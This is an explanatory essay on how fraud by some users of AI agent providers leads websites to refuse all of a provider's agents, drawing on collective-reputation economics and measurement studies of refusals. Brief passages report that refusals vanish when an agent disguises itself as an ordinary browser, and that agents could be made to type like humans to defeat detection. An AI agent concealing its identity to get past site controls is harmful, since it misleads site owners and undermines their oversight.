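# How abusive users of an AI provider cost its other users the trust of websites

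## What a site sees when an AI agent visits

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on the web for a person, such as filling in forms, comparing flights and buying things. The model only produces text. The software around it feeds the model a screenshot or a stripped-down copy of a web page, the model's output names the next action (click this button, type that date), and an ordinary browser performs it. This repeats until the task ends. Most people get their agents from a provider, a company that runs models and agents for many users at once, like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude.

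When an AI agent visits a website, the site receives little information, so it often cannot tell one of the provider's users from another. If a few users place fraudulent orders, the site's owner may block all traffic from that provider, including agents working for people who did nothing wrong.

Cloudflare filters visitors for website owners. More than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Cloudflare sells the filtering, so it has some interest in the problem looking big, and "automated" also includes search engines and simple scripts. Its position paper on agents, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published five weeks later, gave no figure for agent traffic alone, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14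 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user types "book me a cheap flight to Lisbon in May," and the AI provider starts a browser on one of its own machines to do it. The browser sends an airline's site a request for a page, which begins with a few lines describing the software that sent it. The request comes from the provider's internet address. The user's laptop never contacts the airline, so the airline gets neither the user's home internet address nor the cookies (small files that sites store in a browser) that might have let it recognize a returning customer.

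The request usually also passes through an intermediary before it reaches the airline, since many site owners route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai. The intermediary's machines pass the request on, refuse it, or answer with a challenge, which is a puzzle or background check that the browser has to complete first. If the intermediary lets the request through, the airline's server returns the page, the provider's browser loads it, and the model picks the next click. One booking can take dozens of such exchanges, and a refusal at any of them can end the task.

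Some agents run in the browser on the user's own computer rather than on the provider's machines. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, and five worked this way, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Their requests come from a home or office connection, and a site cannot tell the agent from the user by IP address or declared name. Misuse of a local agent therefore mostly harms the reputation of the user's own address. Users come to depend on one another's conduct when the provider hosts their agents. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's position paper deals mainly with hosted agents.

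### What the site can observe

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) starts from the fact that a server receives a request but cannot see the end user behind it. Site owners therefore rely on partial signals, which the visitor sends either unavoidably or by choice.

Each request to a site normally carries a line called the User-Agent, in which the sending software identifies itself. Google's hosted agent puts "Google-Agent" there, and OpenAI's tool for fetching a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it puts "ChatGPT-User." Anyone can put those names in a request, though. The ticket seller SeatGeek says it checks the cryptographic signatures that some providers now attach to their requests because anyone could otherwise pose as ChatGPT's agent. Many agents also run on a standard browser and send its standard name, which doesn't identify them as agents.

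Site owners can use robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site, to list which parts each robot may fetch, identifying robots by the names they declare. About 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. The file records the site owner's preference but doesn't block any robots, as Lee and Becker note in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for Cloudflare.

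Robots.txt is also less effective at controlling agents than crawlers. Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. OpenAI states that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, for the same reason. Its documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the tools that follow robots.txt until December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic, by contrast, lets owners use the file to turn away its equivalent, Claude-User. The argument for ignoring the file is reasonable, since nobody expects a person's browser to consult it, but ignoring it leaves an owner who wants no agents with few options short of blocking them outright.

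The internet address is much harder to fake, since the reply has to go back to it. Providers therefore publish the ranges of addresses they use. OpenAI keeps a separate list for each of its bots, and Google has one just for its hosted agents. These lists, together with signatures, let a site confirm an agent's provider, and an agent confirmed this way is called verified. In *IP Range for Bot Detection Allow list*, a June 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a site owner named Julian explained that his site was blocking OpenAI's bots only because it couldn't verify their addresses. He then found that the lists already existed.

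A site's owner or the intermediary may also distrust an address because an attack came from it last week. Some organizations publish blocklists, which are lists of internet addresses or domains with a bad record, and others use them to refuse traffic from sources that have never harmed them. Judging an address by its history works well when only one person uses it, but offices, mobile networks and VPNs (services that relay many customers' traffic) put large numbers of people behind a single address. Cloudflare describes a server that allows each client 10 requests per second and raises the limit to 100 for an address it infers is shared. Far more people share an AI provider's address pool, the set of addresses from which it sends its users' traffic. If the provider publishes those addresses, a site can tell which company sent a request but not which customer asked for it.

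A script on a web page can also read the visitor's screen size, fonts, number of processor cores, time zone and other details, which together often form a distinctive technical fingerprint. Wang and two colleagues built a test site, ran each of seven agents through 1,000 trials of booking flights, shopping and posting on a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks.

The 56 students produced 57 different fingerprints. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, produced 7 across all its trials, and Manus, a cloud agent from Meta, produced 5. ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. A site visited by such an agent records the provider's machine, so visits from different customers probably look much alike too.

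Behavior on the page reveals more. Some agents paste whole sentences into a form. Manus types, but with about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, on which people press Cmd+V. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a human or a particular agent, and scored it with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Browser fingerprints alone gave about 0.82, while typing, scrolling and mouse movement gave above 0.99. In the same study, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. The test used one purpose-built site and students from one university, and providers could make their agents type more like people, so the near-perfect score may not last. Even a perfect score would only identify the product, so a site still couldn't tell one ChatGPT customer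 from another.

A site also records how agents behave over days, including pages fetched per minute, failed logins, and orders that a cardholder later disputes. A provider's bad reputation comes from these records. The site owner can trace them only to the provider, unless the user signs in to an account at the site or the provider passes along an identifier for each user.

### What trust buys

Shared reputation is the trust that sites give to all traffic from one provider, based on the past conduct of all its users. It affects whether a user's agent works. A site that trusts the provider serves the page, presents fewer challenges, and lets the agent open an account, sign in and pay.

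Providers openly ask sites for this trust. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI gives instructions for site owners who use Akamai, Cloudflare, Vercel or the security firm HUMAN, and encourages sites to let its verified browser through at sign-in and checkout, where a refusal hurts users most and a fraudster does the most damage. Site owners on Vercel don't have to do anything, while those on Akamai have to create a custom category for the agent and set it to "Allow."

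Intermediaries raise the stakes because one of their decisions can affect many sites. Lee and Becker put Cloudflare's share at more than 20% of web domains. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and to become verified, an operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. An operator can lose that status, which Lee and Becker consider a strong deterrent.

Well-behaved agents can still be blocked, however. In the same post, Cloudflare announced that from September 15, 2026 it would block agents by default on pages with ads, for all domains newly joining its service. The owners of those pages want humans to look at the ads, so a blocked agent is not in itself evidence that the provider's users have been abusive.

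### Misuse by users, and what the provider does itself

Misuse by users means harm that a user does to a site through an agent. One user has an agent place orders with stolen card numbers, and the shop ships the goods, then loses the money when the real cardholder disputes the charge. Another has an agent try passwords leaked from a different service on account after account. A third sends agents to copy a competitor's entire catalog, thousands of pages at a time, and the competitor pays for the bandwidth. Providers train their models to refuse some of these tasks, but a user can make a task sound innocent or split it into steps that look harmless.

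Providers also send bots to sites for their own purposes, mainly to collect text for training models. Lee's *The age of agents*, a 2025 post for Cloudflare, distinguishes these bots from agents by whom they work for. A training crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot does one repetitive job for the company that owns it, while an agent does whatever its user asks. Cloudflare's public bot directory has a field for this distinction, and Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists that agent as one that end users can control.

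The remedy for lost trust depends on whether the provider's crawlers or its users' agents caused the loss. An owner who objects to training can block GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot by name and still admit the same company's agents. A provider that loses trust through its crawling cannot win it back by expelling customers. Some cases fall in between. If a user asks for something harmless and a badly designed agent reloads a failing page five hundred times, the owner's logs look much as they would under an attack, but the fault is the provider's.

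### Externalities and common-pool resources

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' laundry. The factory makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay for the washing. A user who abuses a site through an AI agent also creates externalities. The site pays for the disputed order, which is the central complaint in Cloudflare's position paper, and the provider's other users face refusals and extra challenges. The abuser has no reason to take either group into account.

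A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of and is depleted by use. An ocean fishery is an example, because keeping boats out is difficult and a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. A radio broadcast is also hard to restrict, but it doesn't qualify because listeners don't use it up. Nor does a private pond, which can run out of fish but has an owner who can lock the gate. In a fishery, each boat's owner gains the full value of an extra catch and bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so the fleet tends to take too much even when every captain can foresee the result.

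Shared reputation resembles the fishery in that every user of the provider draws on it, usually without knowing it exists, and one user's fraud leaves less of it for the rest. Unlike fishing, though, ordinary use does not deplete it, and only abuse does. When a customer's agent books a flight and pays for it, the airline's opinion of the provider stays the same or improves slightly.

The bigger difference is that a provider can control who uses its service. It can ask for a payment card or phone number at sign-up, limit what new accounts may do, and expel users who misbehave. It also has a commercial reason to do so, which nobody has in an open sea. But an expelled user may be able to come back under another email address. The provider must also first notice the misuse, and the site often has the evidence. A chargeback, for example, reaches the shop weeks after the order, and the shop's owner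 may find it easier to block the provider than to report one of its customers.

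## Why one user's misuse costs all the others

### When refusing everyone pays

A site that cannot tell a provider's users apart has to treat them all alike, so its decision turns on what the average visit is worth. Suppose an ordinary visit brings the site b, an abusive visit costs it h, and s is the abuse share of visits. Admitting the provider's traffic is worthwhile only while

(1 − s)b > sh

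and refusing everyone becomes the better choice once s passes b/(b + h).

A shop might earn 2 cents on average from an ordinary agent visit, since most agents only look up a price, and lose $50 whenever an agent orders with a stolen card. It would then lose money on a provider's visits if more than about 1 in 2,500 (0.02/50.02) were abusive, so it would do better to refuse a provider even if 99.9% of that provider's visits were harmless.

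A single fraudulent order can make a provider's agents unprofitable for a shop. If the agents make 10,000 visits a month and three of them are fraudulent, the shop comes out about $50 ahead. A fourth, which takes another $50 worth of goods, leaves it 8 cents behind. If the owner then refuses the provider, the shop turns away 9,996 ordinary visits as well as the four fraudulent ones. If each ordinary visit is worth 50 cents to the user, those users lose about $5,000 a month.

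The share of abusive visits a site can tolerate varies widely. A public timetable that gains a fifth of a cent from an ordinary visit and loses 2 cents of computing to an abusive one can tolerate 1 abusive visit in 11. Timetables may therefore admit a provider with an abuse share of 1 in 1,000 while shops block it.

For some sites b is zero or less. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could help people get around platforms that make their money by capturing and steering attention. Such a platform may lose from every agent visit, even an honest one, and would then refuse agents even if none were abusive. A provider can't change that by catching more abusers.

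The shop also has to estimate s from very few events. Suppose the true share is 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the most the shop can tolerate, and 500 of the provider's visits reach the shop each month. About 1 in 20 shops of that size will see a fraudulent order in any given month, and the abuse share will look like 1 in 500 to their owners. An owner who refuses the provider on that evidence makes an understandable mistake. An intermediary that pools the records of many sites can estimate s much more accurately.

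### Challenges and single-user blocks

The shop can present a challenge instead of admitting or refusing every visit. Suppose the challenge drives away 1 in 10 ordinary visits and stops 9 in 10 abusive ones. On average, an ordinary visit is then worth 1.8 cents and an abusive attempt costs $5, so the refusal threshold rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 280.

The challenge also costs the shop some ordinary business, so it isn't worth using when the abuse share is very low. With these numbers, the shop should admit everyone freely when the share is below about 1 in 22,500, challenge them between that and 1 in 280, and refuse everyone above that. The provider's users now keep their access up to an abuse share nine times higher than before, but they start to meet challenges at a share nine times lower than the old cutoff for refusal.

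A challenge only helps if it separates the fraudster from the ordinary user, which is hard when both send the same agent in the same browser. A puzzle designed to stop bots will stop both agents or neither, so the shop needs to test the person behind the agent, for example with a sign-in, a code sent to a phone, or a confirmation from the cardholder's bank.

Pattison and colleagues would make this restraint a general norm. Their principle of "proportional restriction" allows a platform to restrict agents only to address a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available. In the range where a challenge pays, following the norm is already in the shop's interest. Above 1 in 280, the norm is harder to defend to a shop owner, because the shop loses money if it admits the provider on any terms it can offer.

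Blocking individual users also raises the threshold. If a fraudster would have placed ten bad orders, but the shop recognizes and refuses him after the first, the average loss per attempt falls from $50 to $5 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 250. These figures are optimistic, since the shop may not learn of the fraud for weeks. The larger gain is that the shop no longer has to make one decision for everybody, so it can keep serving customers with clean histories whatever the others do.

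### A model of shared reputation

The threshold explains why a site refuses everyone, but not why a group would let its conduct get that bad when all its members stand to lose. Agricultural economists have studied this question because many foods are sold under a shared name. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) examines Washington apples, which shoppers buy because they trust the state's name, without knowing who grew them.

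In their model N identical growers each sell one unit of fruit at every moment. Grower i chooses a quality, q, and pays a cost c(q) that rises ever more steeply. Buyers can't judge the fruit before eating it, so the price, p(R), depends on the group's reputation, R. Reputation moves toward the average quality of all N growers at a speed λ:

dR/dt = λ(average q − R)

With λ = 0.5 a year, for instance, reputation closes about 40% of its distance to actual quality in a year.

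A grower who improves the fruit a little pays the whole extra cost, c′(q). The average rises by only 1/N of the improvement, so reputation climbs at λ/N. If μ stands for what one more unit of reputation is worth to this grower over time, the best choice satisfies

c′(q) = μλ/N

and the more growers there are, the less each one spends on quality. Winfree and McCluskey then look for the steady state, where reputation has stopped moving and equals quality. There

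p′(R) = (1 + rN/λ)c′(q)

where r is the rate at which growers discount future income. On the left is the extra price that one more unit of reputation brings. A lone grower with unlimited patience would improve quality until that equaled the extra cost, c′(q). The term rN/λ measures how far short of this the growers stop, and it gets bigger when there are more of them, when they care less about the future and when buyers learn slowly.

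To see the size of the effect, let p = 20√R, c = q²/2, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. The condition becomes 10/√q = (1 + 0.1N)q, which gives these results:

| Growers (N) | Quality and reputation | Price | Each grower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 34.2 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

Each of the hundred growers spends almost nothing on quality and still earns about 40% less than a lone grower would.

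Winfree and McCluskey's steady-state formula depends on a doubtful assumption, that when reputation rises slightly, all the other growers raise their quality by the same amount. They infer this from the fact that quality and reputation are equal in the steady state, but two quantities can be equal at one point without changing together near it. If each grower instead takes the others' quality as fixed, the condition becomes p′(R) = N(1 + r/λ)c′(q), and quality falls to 0.94 with only ten growers and to 0.20 with a hundred. Quality still falls as the number of growers rises, and the free-riding is worse than in their formula.

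They propose an enforceable minimum quality standard. If all hundred growers had to supply quality of 4.4, each would eventually earn 32.3 instead of 18.9. They also consider having the group threaten to let quality drop for a while whenever its reputation falls below the agreed level, but doubt this would work with so many growers.

The Washington industry did try a rule. Growers were selling the previous year's apples as fresh, so it persuaded the state legislature to ban most such sales after October 1. A packing house, Evans Fruit Company, sued, and in September 2002 a county judge ruled in its favor. Winfree and McCluskey also cite an earlier study, co-written by McCluskey, which found that the apples' reputation was positive but declining between 1996 and 1999. The decline fits the model, but data on one state's apples over four seasons can't show that the number of growers caused it.

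All of this assumes that buyers cannot trace an apple to its grower. If they could, a grower who improved the fruit would collect the full return, and other growers could no longer free-ride.

### From growers to users

An AI provider's users benefit much less from their group's reputation than apple growers do. Reputation sets the price of every apple a grower sells, while a user with a good group reputation just gets an errand done with fewer interruptions. The user also probably doesn't know that sites judge the provider's customers as a group. With a million members, the formula above gives a quality of about 0.002.

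Most users presumably still behave well, because they give up nothing by doing so. Growing a better apple takes money, but few people who want a flight to Lisbon would pay with a stolen card even if nobody could trace it. The share of visits that are abusive therefore depends mainly on who joins and very little on how many people do. If 1 visit in 10,000 is fraudulent, the site's calculation is the same whether the provider has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Growth does harm if the provider achieves it by dropping checks at sign-up, and it increases the number of innocent people affected when a site refuses the provider's users.

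The users who value the provider's reputation most may be the ones who intend to abuse it. Winfree and McCluskey say that a producer "extracts" reputation by selling poor goods at a price that earlier good ones earned. A fraudster does the same, since his order goes through only because the shop trusts the provider. An excellent reputation therefore attracts him to a provider. He has no stake in preserving it, because he can move to another provider when sites start refusing this one. A minimum standard would restrain him only if somebody enforced it.

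### Newcomers and old offenses

Misuse also affects people who join after it happens. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published as an article in 1996) models how. Members of a group deal with outsiders who know the group's general record but only part of each member's past. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it benefits them. An outsider offers each member either a valuable task that requires trust or a safer, less valuable one, much as a site might offer full or restricted access.

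Trust can sustain itself in this setting because opportunists behave well to keep getting the valuable task. Distrust can also sustain itself, because a clean record brings no benefit when outsiders suspect everyone.

A made-up example shows how a group gets from one to the other. Suppose 30% of members are honest, 10% are cheats and 60% are opportunists. In each period, 10% of the members leave and newcomers with the same mix replace them. An outsider has a 50% chance of knowing about a member's past cheating, and offers the valuable task only to someone who is at least 75% likely to behave. As long as the opportunists behave, a member with no known offense is 94% likely to behave, and so gets the task.

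Now suppose that a one-time temptation leads all the opportunists to cheat in a single period, and that they keep cheating because they have already spoiled their records. In the next period, a member with no known offense is only 53% likely to be trustworthy. Even if every opportunist who joins later behaves perfectly, the figure doesn't get back above 75% until the seventh period. Newcomers would have to behave well for six periods without being rewarded for it. If they gain enough by cheating, they will cheat too, the next newcomers will face the same prospect, and trust will never return, even after nearly all the original offenders have left. A brief crackdown also fails, because it ends before honesty is rewarded. Tirole presents this as an example and doesn't claim that corruption always rises faster than it falls.

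Someone who opens an account with an AI provider the day after a wave of fraud is in the newcomer's position, because sites cannot see how old the account is. The downward spiral is less likely, since it requires many opportunists, and few people will turn to card fraud because a shop has refused their agent. If a provider's bad reputation lasts, the more likely reason is that a site that refuses all of the provider's visits gets no new evidence about them.

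### The provider as brand owner

Unlike growers, a provider's users answer to a company that can expel them. Tirole treats this situation separately, with the example of a car buyer who doesn't know which worker built the car. The buyer judges the manufacturer, which fires workers it catches doing bad work. The threat of dismissal deters a worker only if the job is worth keeping, and a job is worth more at a firm whose good reputation brings high prices. A firm with a poor reputation is therefore less able to deter bad work, and Tirole thinks that mass dismissal, including of honest workers, may be the only way to restore its reputation.

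The threat of expulsion also deters abuse better when websites trust the provider. Users have more reason to protect an account that gets their agent into nearly every site than an account with a provider that most sites refuse. A provider should therefore find it easier to keep a good reputation than to rebuild one.

Expulsion is also a weaker deterrent if the user can come back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller who can keep serving customers honestly or cheat once, take the money and start over under a new identity. Honesty is more profitable only if starting over costs enough, counting both the price of a new identity and the business lost while its reputation grows. The paper's main example is AI agents that trade over blockchains, where anyone can create a new identity cheaply.

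A provider's abusive user has even less to lose, since he has no reputation of his own at the shop. Suppose each order gets him $400 worth of goods on a stolen card, and opening a new account takes a $20 subscription and ten minutes. If the provider expels him after every order, replacing the account costs him only 5% of the value of the goods. Sign-up checks that are hard to pass twice would make expulsion a stronger deterrent, and so would a deposit that he forfeits, though Gatta and colleagues find that this kind of stake also makes honest operation more expensive.

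*Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz 2022) analyzes the situation closest to a provider's. A "global" player, such as a fast-food franchisor, works in many markets under one brand, and each market has its own "local" player, such as the owner of one outlet. Customers get a good product only if both players make an effort, and they see only noisy signals of its quality. One of the paper's examples is the 2014 Burger King scandal in Germany. After an undercover report on poor hygiene at outlets in Cologne, the company blamed the individual outlets, but German customers blamed the whole brand.

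In the model, pooling every market's record under one name helps customers learn more about the global player, who then has a stronger reason to make an effort, but it also lets each local player hide among the others. A shared brand is best if all the players are global, and separate names are best if they are all local. With a mix of the two, a shared brand can be better if the players care enough about the future, but there is a limit to how big it should get.

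A larger record of visits makes it easier to tell a careful AI provider from a careless one. Suppose 1 in 10,000 visits from the careful provider is abusive, and 1 in 1,000 from the careless one. A shop that receives 500 visits a month from each will see no fraud from either in most months, so it can't tell them apart. An intermediary that sees 100,000 visits from each will count about 10 abusive visits from the careful provider and about 100 from the careless one. A large pooled record therefore gives the provider good reason to screen its users, but gives the users themselves no reason to behave.

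Nocke and Strausz also explain why some undeserved refusals may be unavoidable. Because the signals are noisy, customers sometimes see a bad one even when everybody has done their job. If customers always forgave bad signals, nobody would have a reason to keep making an effort, so in the model a false alarm must sometimes end customers' trust. Likewise, a site that never refused a provider would give it little reason to police its users.

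Nocke and Strausz find that a brand owner can limit free-riding by giving local players a larger share of the revenue than of the costs. A franchisor can do that in its contracts, but an AI provider's users pay the provider and have no revenue to share. A franchisor also chooses its outlets one by one, while a provider may accept anyone with a working payment card.

### What a shared name gives its members

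Sharing a name can also make members behave better. In *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017) imagine two limousine drivers who work for one company. Customers read the last two passengers' reviews, and the company chooses whether the reviews name the driver. A driver with two excellent reviews under his own name has little to gain from a third and may stop trying. If the reviews don't name the driver, customers can never be that sure of either one, so another excellent review always helps. But each driver may also leave the effort to the other. The paper finds that the shared name works better when drivers care mostly about the near future, especially in trades where good work takes rare skill and customers already expect most sellers to have it.

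In an earlier draft, Neeman and colleagues (2016) found another case, in which a single failure marks a seller as incompetent and customers expect little to begin with. A seller with its own name might give up after one failure. Under a shared name, the failure does less damage because customers know the other seller may be competent, so there is still a reason to try.

These results depend on each member's conduct visibly affecting the shared record, as it does when two drivers each supply about half of the reviews. One user among a million contributes almost nothing to the record. The incentive might carry over better to the few providers that share the label "verified agent" at an intermediary, because one company's conduct affects what that label is worth.

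Sharing a provider's name helps ordinary users get access to websites. Most people who send an agent to a particular shop have never been there before, so the shop has no record by which to judge them. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point about producers too small to build a reputation alone. A shared brand gives buyers more information about past quality, which can make good conduct worthwhile for sellers whose own sales would never get them noticed. When a provider's earlier users have a good record, a first-time user benefits from it, which would not happen if sites judged each user separately.

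A group like this may not hold together, however. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) finds that the members who can supply quality most cheaply always do better by leaving and selling under their own names, so the group breaks up unless it pays them to stay. Among an AI provider's users, the most likely to leave are large business customers with spotless records, who might ask for their own addresses. Suppose 300 of the provider's million monthly visits to shops are abusive, a share of about 1 in 3,300, which the shop with the $50 loss will tolerate. If a business customer with 400,000 clean visits moves out, the share among the rest rises to 1 in 2,000 and the shop refuses them, even though nobody's conduct has changed.

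Fleckinger and colleagues also show that free-riding by some members of a group can spur others to do better, because it lowers the group's reputation and so raises the reward for work that the market recognizes as good. That result comes from markets where good work gets publicity, as when a critic praises a wine. It probably doesn't carry over to websites, which mostly get bad news about agents. A stolen card leads to a disputed charge, but nobody reports an honest booking.

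### Commons or property

Some researchers have applied the theory of fisheries and pastures to reputation. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how communities manage pastures, forests and irrigation water by their own rules, without a private owner or a government in charge. Megyesi and Mike (2016), in *Organising collective reputation*, argue that a shared reputation has the same structure as those resources. They examined two groups of Hungarian winemaking businesses that had set up quality assurance to protect a joint name, and found that the conditions Ostrom considered favorable for managing a commons also helped the winemakers. Both groups had already organized, so we can learn little from them about how often such attempts fail.

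Kucsera and Mike (2020), in *A kollektív cselekvés vállalkozói* ("Entrepreneurs of collective action"), studied how the rules came about in the wine communities of Csopak, Balaton, Szekszárd and Eger. A winemaker there can free-ride by using the shared name on poor wine or by leaving others to pay for the common effort. The rules against both are themselves a shared good, and everyone would rather somebody else wrote and enforced them. In these communities, a few respected people with deep local roots and long-term plans took on that work. Kucsera and Mike note that groups generally find it harder to cooperate when they are large, very mixed or have members who come and go. Gal and Jambor (2020), who studied prices of Hungarian wines, likewise found that similarity among members was essential to agreeing on higher standards.

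An AI provider's users satisfy none of these conditions. There may be millions of them, with little in common, and they join and leave at will without ever meeting, so they are unlikely to govern themselves as winemakers do.

The provider can set rules and expel users without anyone's consent, which makes its reputation closer to private property than to a commons. But abuse costs the provider only the business it loses when websites' refusals annoy its users, so it may rationally police less than the sites and its own users would like. Calling the reputation a commons correctly describes how the gains and losses are divided, although it exaggerates how hard it is to keep people out.

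The commons comparison fits providers better than it fits the users of a single provider. Nobody owns the trust that sites place in AI agents as a class, and one provider can damage it for the rest. Pattison and colleagues describe something similar happening recently. Early agents such as PerplexityBot ignored robots.txt and disguised the signs that sites use to recognize bots. After reports of soaring traffic, site owners denounced bots of every kind and tried harder to block them.

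The big providers are few enough that they could agree on standards, as winemakers do. But anyone can run an agent on a freely downloadable model, so the providers can't control who joins the group. An intermediary's list of verified agents partly solves this by separating listed agents from the rest, although the intermediary sets the terms, not the providers. The list works only if being on it benefits an agent, and for now it may not. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that most refusals of openly declared agents vanished once the same agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. A provider that disguises its agents can therefore escape the bad reputation it helped create, while the providers that identify theirs are left with it.

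## Finding out whether sites refuse a provider, and why

A provider can see that sites are refusing its agents, because its own machines receive the refusals, but it is harder to learn why. Sites usually refuse with an error code or a puzzle, and a shop that has lost money to the provider's customers may send the same code as one that turns away all robots. If the provider blames its users for every refusal, it will spend money on policing that wins back no access, but if it never blames them, it may miss abuse that is getting its other users refused.

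### The same visit under different names

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, by Mu Chen, Zhimei Chen and Fakhri Karray, measures refusals on a large scale with a method called PARALLAX. A program opens the same page many times within a minute or two, changing only the name it declares in the User-Agent line. If a site serves the page to "Chrome" but refuses "ChatGPT-User," the name is almost certainly the reason, because the address and software stay the same and the time hardly changes.

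In each round, the researchers visit a site as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. They also visit under 15 other declared identities in random order. They count a refusal only if all three Chrome visits succeed and the visit under another identity gets an error, a challenge, a block notice or no answer within 25 seconds. This excludes sites that are down or that refuse everyone from the researchers' network. The middle Chrome visit is used to measure false alarms, and it failed on only 0.2% of sites.

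In October 2026 they ran this on the 10,000 most popular domains in Tranco, a public ranking. Many of those domains serve no web page, refuse Chrome or duplicate another domain, which left 4,705 sites with valid data. On each site they visited the home page and up to two other pages.

| Declared name | What it is | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| Unknown bot | a name that belongs to no company | 5.7% |
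| Claude-User | Anthropic's page fetcher for users | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity's page fetcher for users | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's page fetcher for users | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

About one site in five refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User but served the same page to the same machine when it called itself Chrome. In a repeat test four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names happened again.

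The fifth of popular sites that refused visits under ChatGPT's name may have been refusing impostors, because none of the visits came from OpenAI. The researchers sent them from a campus network, a home connection and a data center in Australia, and checked that none of these addresses appeared in the lists that AI companies publish. A site that checked a visitor's address against those lists would have found that the claim to be ChatGPT was false. The figure for Googlebot fits this explanation, because few popular sites want to keep out Google's search engine, but many have long refused visitors who falsely claim to be Googlebot.

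The researchers then asked Anthropic's real fetcher, through the product, to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Claude-User. It received 77% of them. It declined to open another 14% because of robots.txt or an owner's opt-out, the sites blocked only 2%, and the rest ended in errors. The real fetcher also runs different software from the imitation, so its address may not fully explain the difference. Still, most refusals of the imitation seem to come from sites distrusting a visitor that could not prove it was Claude-User.

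PARALLAX does not measure misuse by users, because the researchers made all the visits themselves and harmed nobody. If past fraud by Claude's users had turned these sites against Anthropic, they should have refused the real fetcher too, but few did. That is mildly reassuring for one provider, but the fetcher only reads public pages, where a fraudster can do little damage. The researchers deliberately left out sign-in and cart pages, and a shop that lets Claude read its catalog may still refuse it at checkout.

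A few intermediaries make most of these decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai stood in front of 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which looks like general suspicion of robots. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 0.9% refused the unknown bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User. The unknown bot may get through because it makes no claim that Cloudflare could check and find false.

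Site owners seldom announce that they refuse a provider's agents. About 88% of the refusals of agents' fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid those fetchers, so a provider that relies on robots.txt to find out which sites refuse its agents will miss most of them.

Refusals also vary with the kind of site. About 37% of travel sites and 29% of shops refused the fetchers that work for users, but under 12% of software and documentation sites did. Among less popular sites, ranked from 10,000 to a million, only 8–11% refused these fetchers, while about 20% or more refused training crawlers.

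A refusal can mislead the user as well as delay them. The researchers gave six language models the block pages from 38 refusals and asked them to summarize the site and say what it offered. The answers nearly always differed materially from those based on the real page. A user who asks about a hotel may therefore get a wrong answer without learning that the hotel's site refused the agent.

### Refusals by merchants

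In a smaller study, *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. On September 30, 2026, they visited each home page with a simple page-fetching program and an automated browser, both openly identified as research probes.

Neither program could read the home page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. The failure rate was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, although the travel figure comes from only 35 sites. Of these 105 sites, 76 actively challenged or refused both programs. The other failures included timeouts and pages that arrived without any text.

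The 18.9% is more than three times the rate at which sites refused PARALLAX's unknown bot, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. PARALLAX excludes any site that fails to serve Chrome. The merchant study sent no ordinary visit for comparison, so it also counts as refusals sites that were broken that day or closed to visitors from Canada, where the probes were. Merchants also refuse bots more often than most sites do. In PARALLAX, about 12% of shops and 18% of travel sites refused the unknown bot.

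De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also looked closely at four large merchants. An airline, a resort and a hotel refused the declared probes at the pages where they make their offers. An ordinary browser, operated by an AI assistant while a person approved each step, could read all three. The researchers don't claim that the declared name caused the refusals, because the two kinds of visit also differed in other ways. The study gives a provider a useful idea of how often merchants refuse an unknown visitor that identifies itself honestly. It can't show whether they would refuse a known company, since the probes had no signature and no intermediary had registered them.

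### Why sites refuse

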